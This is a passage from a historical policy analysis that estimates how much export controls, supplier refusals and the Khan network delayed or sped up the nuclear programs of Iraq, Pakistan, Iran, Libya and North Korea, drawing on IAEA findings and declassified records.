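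Iraqi officials had buried the equipment, dug it up again and moved it from site to site. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of the inspection reports, guards kept the second inspection team waiting at the front gate of a military camp while a convoy tried to leave by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. In July 1991 Iraq admitted to enriching uranium but still did not admit to working on a weapon.

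The inspectors made their most useful discovery that September, when they seized a large store of documents about Petrochemical Project 3, the code name of the main program. Iraqi officials took back most of the documents for about six hours and removed the papers on weapon design. The inspectors had kept enough to prove that the site at Al Atheer, which Iraq called a materials research centre, existed to develop and produce nuclear weapons. Even so, the inspectors complained in a report to the UN Security Council that Iraq's written answers that October were "vague and general."

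The store held nothing on centrifuges. Iraq did not identify the foreigners who had helped with them until late 1993. In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the centrifuge work, left the country. Iraq then handed over another large collection of papers, which it said he had hidden on a farm, and disclosed much that it had concealed. Iraqi officials still denied that their intelligence service had helped buy equipment. When the inspectors produced papers showing that it had, the officials said its role had been so small that they had forgotten it. The notes of a later briefing to the UN Security Council (1997) mention several hundred pages on the subject.

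By 1997 the IAEA had made more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites. It concluded that Iraq had run a very well-funded program that aimed to build its first weapon in 1991. It found no sign that Iraq had built one or made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. About 5 grams of that was plutonium, which Iraqi chemists had separated at Tuwaitha from material irradiated in the Soviet reactor.

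The evidence for Iraq's account is uneven. The seized documents support what it said about electromagnetic separation. For centrifuges, the inspectors had many drawings but hardly any technical reports, and Iraq gave them only a few minor examples of the documents its foreign advisers had supplied. The inspectors often had to rely on officials who had been lying to them for years for information on centrifuges.

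### Five ways to enrich uranium

Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 a little more than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different places. The method wastes a lot of electricity, but much of the wartime American work on it had long been public.

Iraq made this its main method at the end of 1981. Its officials told the IAEA that it left out centrifuges and lasers because they were more complex and required equipment subject to export controls. This is the most direct evidence that controls changed the course of the program. But the officials gave both reasons, so we can't tell whether complexity alone would have deterred Iraq.

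Iraq planned electromagnetic enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, each meant to make 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. Research began in 1982, but engineers didn't start installing separators at Tarmiya until early 1990. Eight of a planned 90 were partly working when the war began. Sharqat was about 80 percent built and had no separators. According to documents that inspectors seized, none of the experimental machines exceeded 20 percent of its design capacity. All the machines together produced about 1.3 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium. It contained roughly 67 grams of uranium-235, about half a percent of what one plant was supposed to make in a year.

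The IAEA's account doesn't name any missing import that held up this method. A foreign company put up many of the main buildings at Tarmiya, and Iraq had plenty of uranium. Its own uranium plant at Al Qaim produced 109 tonnes in six years instead of about 600, but this delayed nothing because Iraq never used the 563 tonnes of uranium concentrate it had bought from Portugal and Niger. The separators caused the delay because Iraq's engineers couldn't make them work well enough.

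Gaseous diffusion, Iraq's second choice, was meant to make slightly enriched uranium, which would have more than tripled the output of the electromagnetic plants. By 1988 Iraq had developed a barrier that might have served for testing, but it could not make the compressors that push the gas through. It approached firms in the United States, Germany, France and Britain, obtained one British compressor and failed to copy it. The IAEA found that Iraq had been slow to see how much industry the method required. Changes of plan also delayed the work. When the team moved to a new site in 1987, it took apart a test rig it had never run and didn't rebuild it.

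From 1988, Iraqi chemists tried two other ways to make slightly enriched uranium, based on published French and Japanese processes. The IAEA reported that they were again trying to improve the electromagnetic plants. The table covers all the methods, with these two combined.

| Method | Bought abroad | Could not get | Made at home | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic, 1982–1991 | Buildings at one plant | No refusal recorded | Separators | Poor performance |
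| Diffusion, 1982–1989 | One compressor | Help with copying it | Barriers | Weak industry |
| Lasers, 1981–1989 | Little | Tightly controlled lasers | A test chamber | Complexity, low priority |
| Centrifuges, 1987–1991 | Designs, advice, parts, machines, materials | Some seized or late shipments | Simpler parts | Precision manufacturing |
| Chemical methods, 1988–1991 | Laboratory equipment | A French test rig and pilot equipment | Chemicals | Still in the laboratory |

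Denial clearly hurt the laser enrichment work, and the IAEA listed difficulty obtaining controlled equipment as one cause of its failure. The UN trade embargo of August 1990 also hurt the chemical enrichment work by blocking the pilot equipment. But neither method was close to producing anything useful. The inspectors described the laser program as badly defined as well as badly equipped, so better equipment would probably not have gotten Iraq enriched uranium any sooner.

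### The German suppliers

In August 1987 the diffusion team became a separate organisation and turned to centrifuges. It started with an old American design from published journals. The engineers had built a machine by the end of the year, but vibration and a poor vacuum kept it from spinning fast enough.

Iraq got help with centrifuges through H&H Metalform, a German engineering firm with seven employees. In 1987 the firm had won an Iraqi contract worth 27.4 million marks for missile work, although its total sales in 1984 had been only about one million. Iraq had also lent the firm money and become its half-owner. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a history on exportcontrols.info based on court evidence and interviews, argues that the firm's main contribution was to introduce Iraq to German centrifuge experts. Two of them had worked for MAN, which developed centrifuges for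 the European enrichment firm Urenco.

Two former MAN employees flew to Baghdad in August 1988, and one brought a thick stack of classified papers. At the laboratory, he fairly easily fixed a vacuum problem that Iraq's engineers had been stuck on. He had 20 years' experience and could hear what was wrong as he approached the machine. Export lists can't easily cover this kind of tacit knowledge. In 1989 one of the two men and a third former MAN employee supplied detailed drawings and some 170 technical reports.

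In December 1988 H&H also contracted to sell Iraq a machine for making centrifuge parts, along with related equipment, for 6.3 million marks. According to exportcontrols.info, the machine arrived at the end of 1989. The IAEA's report mentions a machine of this kind that Iraq received from H&H in the summer of 1990, which may be the same one. German export controls didn't stop the sale, and neither account cites them as a reason for the time between contract and delivery.

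The machine may not have been the main problem. Iraq had received a comparable one from a rival German firm early in 1988, ran into difficulties at once and apparently never used it for centrifuges in the 1980s. The supplier, H&H, then agreed to make about 50 of the parts itself but couldn't meet the specifications, which caused further delay.

Some controls did work. German customs officers at Frankfurt airport seized parts and machine tools that a Swiss manufacturer was sending to Iraq. Iraq also prepared for future refusals. Albright reports that the centrifuge managers bought some parts early, knowing the parts might become obsolete, because they feared they wouldn't be able to get them later. Iraq once bought 100 tonnes of a special steel, far more than it needed at the time. Buying early cost money, but it probably protected the schedule.

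A German court convicted senior H&H officials in 1994 of breaking export laws on conventional arms and ballistic missiles. Prosecutors learned the details of the company's centrifuge help to Iraq in 1995 and 1996 but brought no further charges. This case fits Albright's complaint that Western governments closed particular loopholes only after a major scandal.

In the spring of 1990 Iraq successfully ran a modern centrifuge, and by the middle of the year it was testing one with uranium gas. That was a little under three years after the work began. Kemp's average for reaching a usable technology is about two years, so Iraq was slower than most of that average would suggest, even with secret designs and expert advice. The IAEA still judged that outside help had greatly accelerated the work. Both can be true if Iraq would have been very slow on its own.

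Iraq sometimes turned down help that suppliers offered. In 1987 its weapon designers wanted a foundry for shaping uranium parts and told two German companies that the foundry was for another metal. The companies offered one for about $120 million, or $200 million with the buildings. Khidir Hamza, who then led the weapon-design work, recalled that the companies' representatives guessed the true purpose and helped find cover stories for some of the equipment. His team suspected that the companies might be working with Western intelligence, and Iraq declined the offer.

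Officials of Petrochemical Project 3 told the inspectors that they had avoided foreign assistance because the risk of discovery outweighed the technical benefit. These officials played down every foreign connection, so we shouldn't rely on their word alone. But Hamza's story supports their claim, and it suggests that a government that fears exposure may forgo things its suppliers would have sold. A list of refused exports would not show this effect.

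### The crash effort of 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Soon afterwards, according to Iraqi disclosures in 1995, Hussein Kamel ordered a shortcut. Iraq would take almost 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its French and Soviet reactors instead of enriching its own. The IAEA reported that the deadline for extracting the first of this uranium and turning it into metal was April 1991.

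The fuel was under safeguards, so using it would have broken Iraq's agreement with the IAEA. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha on 19 and 20 November 1990 and found all of it in place. Iraqi engineers were then preparing equipment at the same site to dissolve the fuel. They designed, built and installed the equipment in just over three months and had it ready by early January. They asked Hussein Kamel for permission to start and, according to the Iraqi account, didn't receive it. American and allied aircraft bombed the site later that month. Inspectors later traced all the fuel, confirming that Iraq had not used it.

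Other parts of the plan were less realistic. Some of the fuel needed further enrichment, and Iraq intended to build a small cascade to do this within six months. The IAEA called this schedule utopian because Iraq had not yet run even two centrifuges together.

The crash effort suggests that export controls matter for nuclear fuel as well as for centrifuges. Iraq's quickest route to a bomb depended on fuel that France and the Soviet Union had sold it for research. The IAEA estimated that the plan could have brought the first weapon forward by two years. Iraq would not have had this option if the two suppliers had provided fuel that was unsuitable for a weapon. Removing it would have been a clearer gain than any the record shows from refusing Iraq equipment.

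### When Iraq would have had a bomb

The estimates differ mostly because they refer to different routes and milestones.

| Whose estimate | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's target | First weapon | 1991 |
| Inspectors, as exportcontrols.info reports | Finished design under the crash effort | Middle or end of 1991 |
| IAEA | First 15 kilograms from the electromagnetic plant | 1994 at the earliest, without luck |
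| IAEA | Centrifuge plant able to make 10 kilograms a year | End of 1994 |
| exportcontrols.info | Enough uranium for several weapons a year | Mid-1990s |

The 1991 design date assumed that Iraq would solve some technical problems. It also applied to a device too large for Iraq's Al Hussein missile, and a smaller warhead would have taken significantly longer. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that by 1991 Iraq "stood on the threshold" of a nuclear weapons capability. That fits the crash effort but overstates Iraq's ability to make its own material. The UN Security Council document likewise describes Iraq as close to success in making highly enriched uranium by the electromagnetic method, but its appendix says Iraq would have needed extraordinary luck to make 15 kilograms before 1994.

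The IAEA's dates look more reliable than the exportcontrols.info date because they take account of how far the machines and buildings had progressed. Iraq could have gained about a year by feeding the electromagnetic plant with slightly enriched uranium it had bought from Italy in 1982, but that material was also under safeguards. Some other assumptions favour Iraq. The centrifuge projection assumes that the program would have kept up its pace, although construction of the centrifuge factory was six months behind and Iraq had no plant for making uranium gas in quantity.

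### How much time denial cost

Iraq's enrichment program began at the end of 1981 and, without the Gulf War, would probably have produced enough material for a weapon in 1994. If suppliers had sold it everything it sought, it might have done so sooner.

Iraq may have lost the years between its decision to leave out centrifuges and its decision to pursue them in August 1987 because of controls. The IAEA projected that centrifuges would have produced their first 10 kilograms around the end of 1995, just over eight years after the work started. If Iraq had started at the end of 1981 and worked at the same pace, it would have reached that point early in 1990, about four years before the electromagnetic plant would have. Iraq's own plan allowed about seven years, which would move the date to the end of 1988 and lengthen the delay to a little over five years.

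These figures are upper limits, because they assume that in 1981 Iraq would have chosen centrifuges at once and found equally good advisers. One of the German experts was still at MAN until the early or mid-1980s. If comparable help had become available only in 1984, the delay would be two or three years. If Iraq would have rejected centrifuges anyway because they were too complex, the delay would be zero. The 1987 decision gives some support to this last possibility. Iraq turned to centrifuges when diffusion failed, while the equipment was still controlled, so its planners can't have seen the controls as an absolute barrier.

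Lax controls certainly helped the centrifuge program, but they may not have brought the first bomb closer. If Iraq had taken about six years to build a usable centrifuge, as Australia did, it would have had one in 1993 instead of 1990, so German help might have saved it three years. But the date of the first bomb would still have depended on the electromagnetic plant, which was due to produce enough material in 1994 with or without the centrifuges. German help would have mattered mainly later, by letting Iraq make much more enriched uranium. The IAEA thought centrifuges might have produced some 140 kilograms by the end of 2000.

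Bad management explains much of the rest. Braut-Hegghammer writes of "gross inefficiencies," which fits Hymans's argument that rulers like Saddam ruin their own projects. Iraq worked on diffusion for five years before it understood what the method required, and on electromagnetic separation for eight years to get eight machines partly working. But the engineers who prepared to dissolve the reactor fuel worked fast on the kind of chemical task Iraq was good at, so weak industry may account for some of what looks like mismanagement. The war with Iran, which lasted until 1988, also took money and skilled people away from other work.

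After the change of managers in 1987, the new centrifuge organisation worked for about a year without the German experts and built a machine that it could not run properly. Progress became much faster after the experts arrived. This suggests that foreign expertise mattered more than reorganisation, at least for centrifuges, but the comparison is weak because the engineers were gaining experience throughout.

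The record shows no sign that refused exports harmed the electromagnetic plant, which was likely to produce Iraq's first bomb material. Export controls could therefore have delayed the program only by affecting Iraq's original choice of enrichment method. The evidence supports a delay of anywhere from zero to about five years. The lower half of that range is more plausible because a longer delay requires both that export controls alone ruled out centrifuges in 1981 and that German experts with the necessary skills were already available to hire.

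## Pakistan

Pakistan's case is a more direct test of the effect of refusals than Iraq's. A supplier cancelled a contract for a plant already under construction, other governments then blocked shipments, and an American agency involved recorded its estimate of the time gained. The evidence is limited because inspectors never went through Pakistan's files. Most of it comes from declassified American documents and from A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who ran the centrifuge program.

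Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's president, secretly decided in 1972 to seek nuclear weapons, after Pakistan lost a war with India. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), he began negotiating with a French firm in 1973 for a reprocessing plant. In August 1974, American intelligence did not expect Pakistan to have a bomb before 1980, or at all without extensive foreign help.

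### The French plant

In December 1975 American analysts moved the earliest possible date for a Pakistani bomb to 1978, assuming that Pakistan would have the French plant. The Carter administration cut off development aid over the contract in September 1977. France then proposed changing the plant so that it would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could not be used in a bomb. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto that July, refused. His refusal convinced the French that he wanted a weapon, and they cancelled the contract in 1978. Zia blamed American pressure. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* attributes the cancellation partly to that pressure.

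Pakistan tried to finish the plant at Chashma without the French and sought help in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. In November 1978 the United States asked 12 supplier governments to help stop it. Two French engineers still working at the site kept the French government informed. The building remained an empty shell for decades. A scholarly chapter on the campaign, *We do find this statement of intentions to be disquieting*, counts this as "a measure of non-proliferation success," which seems fair for Chashma.

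But Pakistan could also build a smaller plant. In April 1978 the CIA thought a crude one might take five years. According to a CIA document from November 1982, quoted in Dawn, Pakistan would reportedly start up a reprocessing plant within about two months. If both reports were right, Pakistan had a substitute by early 1983, about five years after the earliest date American analysts had given for a plutonium bomb. The cancellation therefore delayed this route by at most five years, and probably less, because the French plant was only partly built in 1978 and could not have worked that year even if the French had stayed.

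Pakistan also needed spent fuel, and might have had none to process even if it had finished a reprocessing plant. Its only power reactor, at Karachi, was under international safeguards, so using that reactor's fuel meant cheating the inspectors. Pakistan was trying to make fuel outside safeguards, but by 1981 a shortage of zirconium alloy had almost stopped the work, partly because West Germany had agreed not to export zirconium tubes and Norway had rejected a request for the manufacturing equipment.

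Pakistan's first bomb used enriched uranium, as Wood and colleagues note, so the French cancellation delayed it only if plutonium would have been ready sooner. If France had finished the plant and Pakistan had broken safeguards to get enough plutonium by 1982 (a date invented for illustration), Pakistan would have had the plutonium one to four years before it had enough enriched uranium, depending on which date for the uranium is right. If Pakistan would not have risked breaking safeguards, the cancellation did not delay its first bomb.

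### Khan's designs and the unlisted parts

Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco. He gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974 and returned to Pakistan in 1975. In a history by Jack Boureston in Nuclear Engineering International, a veteran of the program says Khan saw so much because the Dutch partner was "in a hurry" to set up a German machine. The Dutch suspected him of spying in 1975 but did not stop him.

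Boureston thinks that American pressure over reprocessing may have led Pakistan to concentrate on enrichment. That pressure can't have been the original reason for the centrifuge program, because Khan had the designs three years before France cancelled the reprocessing deal.

The designs were incomplete. They lacked the Dutch solution to a vibration problem that made centrifuges crash, so Khan's team had to find its own. He also needed parts that Pakistani industry could not make, many of them dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list did not cover. In 1978 British officials discovered that Pakistan was buying inverters from the British operations of the American company Emerson Electric. Britain banned such exports, but too late to stop a shipment. That November it asked other suppliers to impose the same ban. Pakistan then learned to copy the inverters.

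Other governments were slow to follow. A West German diplomat said that his country's controls were "more than adequate," although Pakistan had already bought a lot of dual-use equipment there. Sweden worried about how to control unlisted goods. Even in Britain, Foreign Office minister Douglas Hurd wrote in August 1979 that export controls should be kept to a minimum for the sake of the economy, according to *Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959* (2023), an archive's summary of his letter. Britain wanted the group to list dual-use goods, but until 1992 Washington and London had to persuade governments to block sales one at a time.

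### The two-year estimate

The best evidence of delay is a memorandum by Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*. He worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had initiated nearly all of some 300 requests to foreign governments over the previous three years. He estimated that these requests had delayed the enrichment program by "approximately two years." The delay to reprocessing was harder to assess but probably shorter.

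Williamson reported that French officials, acting on American information, stopped 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge bellows that Pakistan had ordered from one firm, and that Swiss officials seized about 500 rotors, the first part of an order for about 6,500. The campaign was meant to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers by forcing them to make things that Pakistan would rather have bought. Hymans's theory implies that denial and weak organisation interact in this way.

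The two-year figure is open to doubt. The agency was judging its own work, and did so before the plant at Kahuta had made enough material for a bomb. Williamson also didn't explain how he arrived at it, or show that Pakistan's engineers were ready to use the parts they were refused.

In January 1979, before most of the 300 requests, American intelligence thought that Pakistan could test a uranium bomb by 1983, though 1984 was "more likely." The National Security Archive, citing Albright, says that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983. If that date is right, the program matched the forecast or was slightly ahead of it. Either the forecasters had already allowed for the refusals or the refusals delayed the program by less than two years.

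Other evidence points to a later date. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) includes an August 1984 intelligence memorandum estimating that Pakistan was at least two years from having significant quantities of weapons material. If Pakistan reached that point in 1986, it was two or three years behind the 1979 forecast, which fits Williamson's figure. But something other than denied technology may have caused the delay. According to a 1986 American memorandum, Pakistan had recently overcome an important "hurdle" in enrichment, though the released text does not link this hurdle to a missing import.

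Pakistan took eight to eleven years from Khan's return to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. In 1964, Union Carbide forecast that a country like Pakistan would need about nine years with foreign help, although Pakistan also had stolen designs and the forecast may have been too long. Technology denial seems to have delayed the centrifuge program by zero to three years.

### What China supplied

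China's help is partly documented and partly alleged. The evidence that it helped with weapon design is the strongest, because it comes from records made at the time. In June 1982 American officials noted new evidence, apparently from British intelligence, of "significant" Chinese help with design. That October, President Reagan's envoy, General Vernon Walters, showed Zia drawings of weapon designs with Chinese influence. Both records are in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

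The claim that China also supplied weapons-grade uranium rests mainly on Khan. In notes the Washington Post obtained in 2009, he wrote that China had given Pakistan 50 kilograms, enough for two bombs, under a deal Mao Zedong and Bhutto had made in 1976. Rediff's *China's dirty nuke nexus with Pak revealed* reports that he prepared the notes for Pakistani intelligence after his arrest in 2004 for selling nuclear technology abroad, so he may have wanted to show that such deals were state policy. But American officials told the Post that they had known of the transfer for decades and had once confronted China privately, according to The Spokesman-Review. China denied it, and Pakistan's foreign ministry called the Post's report "baseless," according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009).

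Help with enrichment seems to have gone both ways. Kroenig describes Chinese help to Pakistan's plant, but according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), Pakistanis helped China's lagging enrichment program and received uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, in return. Khan claimed that some of this gas was already enriched to 3 percent, which would mean that most of the enrichment work had been done.

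The weapon design probably saved Pakistan less time than the uranium could have. In June 1981, State Department analysts thought Pakistan could probably already build a workable device but would not have the material for a test until 1983. A better design would have made the weapon more reliable and freed some engineers for other work, but it would have given Pakistan a bomb sooner only if the analysts had overestimated its ability to build one.

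The uranium could have given Pakistan a bomb before its own plant produced enough. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017), a blog post that relays Khan's account, dates the delivery to 1981, while the Post gave 1982. By Khan's account, Pakistan stored the uranium until 1985, when it could enrich its own. It then offered to return the loan, and China made it a gift. If Khan was telling the truth, the uranium was an emergency reserve for several years.

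The table assumes Williamson's two-year delay is correct and shows how the refusals and the Chinese uranium together would have changed when Pakistan had enough usable material for one bomb.

| Pakistan's own plant made enough in | Date without refusals | Net effect if the Chinese uranium was usable from 1982 | Net effect if it was usable only from 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1981 | 1 year later | 2 years later |
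| 1986 | 1984 | 2 years earlier | 1 year later |

The net effect therefore ranges from a two-year delay to a two-year gain for Pakistan. If Khan's story about storage is true, the last column, in which China's help won back at most one year, is the better estimate. In November 1978 the State Department did not believe that China would help Pakistan acquire a nuclear capability, so its campaign concentrated on Western firms.

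### When Pakistan had a bomb

The dates in the table are for material. Sources place the first usable weapon anywhere from the mid-1980s to 1990.

| Milestone | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon produced with Chinese help | October 1985 | Unconfirmed US military intelligence report |
| Weapon that aircraft could deliver | 1986 | Koch |
| First weapon | 1990 | Kroenig and Hymans |

By 1986 Pakistan was making enough highly enriched uranium for at least one device, so suppliers' refusal to sell it centrifuge parts can't explain the years after that. Counting the whole period to 1990 as slow progress makes Pakistan's nuclear program look like one of the least efficient, but the later years may reflect Zia's promises to Washington. Reagan told him in December 1982 not to assemble or test a weapon, and a government can keep such a promise by storing a bomb in pieces, with little loss of military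 value.

From 1985 the Pressler amendment made American aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. *Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination* (Reagan 1987) gave that certification in December 1987. The certifications stopped in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Washington needed Pakistan less. If scholars chose 1990 because the certifications stopped, the date may reflect a change in American policy rather than in Pakistan's arsenal.

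### Sanctions and waivers

The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1977, resumed it in October 1978 after the French contract had fallen through, and suspended it again in April 1979 under a law barring aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without safeguards. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter offered Zia $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts." In 1981 Congress agreed to waive the law for five years, and Reagan's multibillion-dollar aid package included F-16 fighters.

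Officials waived the sanctions despite evidence of a weapons program. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that a State Department memorandum of June 1983 cited "unambiguous evidence" that the program was active. In 1984 Reagan told Zia that enriching uranium above 5 percent would be as serious as the other steps he had warned against. Pakistan went above 5 percent, and aid continued. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, complained in 1986 that Zia had "lied to us again."

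The United States nevertheless kept asking other governments to block exports to Pakistan. It did so often in the early 1980s, but it is unclear whether it kept this up later in the decade. Enforcement was uneven even at home. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, for trying to smuggle out switches that can trigger nuclear weapons. He received a lenient plea bargain and was deported. According to Burr, an official at the arms control agency conceded that the State Department might have been reluctant to push harder for fear of upsetting Pakistan.

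Washington made centrifuge parts harder to get while reducing the penalties Pakistan faced for using them. Pakistan's success is good evidence that blocking exports without penalties did not stop a determined government, but poor evidence of what the same export restrictions would have achieved if the sanctions had stayed in force or the allies had controlled dual-use goods in 1975.

### The records that would help

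Kahuta's production records would show whether the plant first had enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in 1983 or 1986. Its workshop and purchasing files would make it possible to test Williamson's estimate, which is right if centrifuges stood unfinished because they lacked bellows or rotors. If finished machines kept crashing instead, the engineers' own problems caused most of the delay. Logs from the small reprocessing plant and the Karachi reactor would provide the same kind of evidence for plutonium.

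American files could help too, but Burr told Dawn that a 1978 report that might shed light on Khan's activities was missing. He feared that somebody had destroyed it.

A Chinese shipping record could confirm that the uranium existed and show whether it arrived in 1981 or 1982, but not whether Pakistan was free to use it in a weapon before 1985. That depended on the terms of the loan, which are probably recorded only in the correspondence between the two governments.

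## Iran, Libya and North Korea

Between about 1987 and 2003, the Khan network, a group of engineers, middlemen and firms around Pakistan's A. Q. Khan, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The sales included the designs Khan had copied in the Netherlands, parts and some complete machines. Libya never built a working plant. Iran ran its first full cascade about 19 years after its first purchase. North Korea made its first bomb with plutonium and later built several centrifuge plants. Because all three had the same supplier, comparing them gives some idea of how much depended on the buyer.

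### What Khan sold

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Clary, in *Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, quotes him as saying that the sales were "invariably initiated at my behest." Albright accepted this only in part. He argued at a Carnegie Endowment event (2010) that someone senior had approved at least some of the transfers to North Korea, but that Pakistan's government had not approved those to Libya or most of those to Iran. Wood and colleagues report that Khan also approached Iraq, which declined because it feared a sting operation.

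The table relies mostly on Nuclear Engineering International, whose history draws on what Iran and Libya told the IAEA.

| Customer | Centrifuge work began | What it bought | First known working cascade or plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1985 | Designs from about 1987, then some 2,000 components | 2006 |
| Libya | Early 1980s | 20 machines and most of the parts for 200 more in 1997, and an order for 10,000 newer ones in 2000 | None |
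| North Korea | 1980s or 1990s | Designs, a few machines and a list of equipment for thousands more, mostly in the late 1990s | 2010, when it revealed a plant |

### Montgomery's argument

Alexander Montgomery's *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005) found that the sales had not significantly shortened development time for any of the three customers. Montgomery was arguing against "proliferation determinists," who believed that only aggressive export controls or regime change could stop determined governments with access to such networks. He thought the customers lacked the tacit knowledge to do much with the hardware and depended on Pakistan, the network's hub. He therefore wanted Washington to concentrate on Pakistan, and to combine rewards for giving up weapons programs with credible threats.

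Montgomery's later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, divides the spread of a technology into four stages. A country gets access to it (diffusion), puts it into production (adoption) and fits it into the rest of its program (integration), and then other governments try to contain the result (stabilization). Khan's customers completed the first stage but got stuck on the next two. They received incomplete and inaccurate plans for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned, with no explanation of why its designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. Some of the parts were used or broken.

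Kemp concludes that Khan's sales slowed the buyers down. He estimates that Pakistan needed six years to get its version of the centrifuge working, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler ones themselves. Because all the customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew which shipments to look for.

It is much easier to show that the hardware helped little than that it did harm. Showing harm would require knowing that Iran or Libya could have built a simpler machine alone in a few years. Kemp's average comes from countries that tried and mostly succeeded, such as Australia and Sweden, so it is weak evidence about Libya. Montgomery himself observes that the governments that seek help are often the least able to use it. If so, they would probably have been slow without it too.

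### Libya

Libya told the IAEA that its first attempt to build a working centrifuge had failed, even with help from a European expert. Its second attempt, with Khan's equipment, went little better. When inspectors arrived in January 2004, they found the parts for the newer centrifuges, the supporting equipment and a precision workshop in unopened boxes.

The boxes are weaker evidence of incompetence than they look, because the large order only started to arrive in December 2002, a year before Libya agreed to give up its weapons programs. The 20 complete machines from 1997 are a better test of Libya's competence, because it had six years to learn from them.

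Libya may have lacked tacit knowledge, though the network sold some of that as well. Experts gave centrifuge training in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and the IAEA was investigating Libya's part in it. If Libyans attended and still could not build a cascade, either the training was not enough or the main problem was something else. Khan later complained that the Iranians and Libyans lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how." He had an interest in making his sales look harmless, but the inspectors' findings on Libya support him. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the program partly as a bargaining chip, which would have given its leaders less reason to hurry.

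Denial can explain very little of this, because Libya received most of what it ordered. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology there, but they watched the network without stopping it until it seemed dangerous. In 2003 they intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, whose cargo they had tracked from the factory.

Refused equipment explains close to none of Libya's two decades of failure to enrich uranium, and this is the most secure estimate for any of Khan's customers. The estimate leaves out hands-on help from foreign technicians, which no government offered Libya. By Kroenig's account, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its plant worked. With similar help, Libya might well have enriched uranium. Counting the lack of such help as denial would give a much larger figure, but there is no record of a government that was willing to provide it and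 then changed its mind.

### Iran's first twenty years

Iran started its centrifuge program in 1985, during its war with Iraq. It later told the IAEA that the program had gone through three phases. Until 1997 it tried to get a single centrifuge to work at a laboratory in Tehran. From 1997 to 2002 it built and tested machines at a company in the suburbs. Then it began installing cascades at Natanz, a site that an Iranian opposition group exposed in August 2002.

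| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Program begins |
| About 1987 | First designs from Khan's network |
| 1999 | First test with uranium gas that Iran has admitted |
| November 2003 | Iran suspends enrichment during talks |
| June 2004 | It resumes making centrifuges |
| January 2006 | It resumes enrichment |
| April 2006 | It tests its first complete cascade, of 164 machines |

Iran faced weak export controls for most of the first phase. It bought special metals and machine tools in Europe, particularly in Germany and Switzerland, and suppliers seem to have trained its staff to use them. Refusals by European firms are therefore a poor explanation for the program's slow start.

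In the 1990s China and Russia withdrew offers of nuclear technology to Iran after the United States objected. This could have delayed Iran more than the denial of any component, since a government that builds a plant also sends people who know how to run it. But Iran belonged to the NPT and would have had to accept inspectors at such a plant. Its engineers could still have used their experience there in secret work, though nobody outside Iran can say how much time that would have saved.

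Comparing Iran with Pakistan gives a rough limit on the effect of denial. Iran took 12 years to get from Khan's designs to its first admitted test with uranium, while Pakistan took about six to get its version of the machine working. The difference is about six of the 21 years between the start of Iran's program and its first cascade. Six years could be too low, because the milestones do not match exactly and Pakistan was itself the target of an American campaign against its suppliers. It is more likely to be too high, because the difference also includes the effects of the war, poor management and whatever Pakistan's engineers did better.

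Denial may have caused some of the delay indirectly. Buyers turned away by reputable firms have to deal with people who sell used and broken centrifuge parts. Montgomery counts these defects against Khan's network, but export controls were one reason Iran bought from it. If no supplier had refused, Iran might have bought better parts sooner, though it would still have had to learn how to assemble them.

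A fair estimate is that denial caused between zero and six of the 21 years, and the evidence of open purchases in Europe favours the lower half of that range. Confidence in this estimate should be low, but would rise if Iran's records showed what its engineers in Tehran were waiting for in the early 1990s.

Iran stopped enriching uranium for 26 months during the talks but stopped making centrifuges for only about seven. The talks, rather than technology denial, therefore delayed its program by between about seven and 26 months, depending on which activity was limiting its progress.

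### How fast Iran added machines

The pace at which Iran added centrifuges changed after its first cascade, which had 164 machines in April 2006. By 2014 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, an average increase of nearly 200 a month. In June 2025 it had almost 22,000 installed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). That was a net gain of about 3,000 in 11 years.

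UN experts who monitored the sanctions on Iran reported that the country was short of special materials for its centrifuges. The shortages clearly did not prevent Iran from building the older model in large numbers, but they may have mattered more for better machines. Iran knew that Khan's design was poor, yet according to Montgomery it could not test its first centrifuge of a new design until 2009. A lack of imports and difficulty making the new parts at home would explain this delay equally well, and each probably made the other worse.

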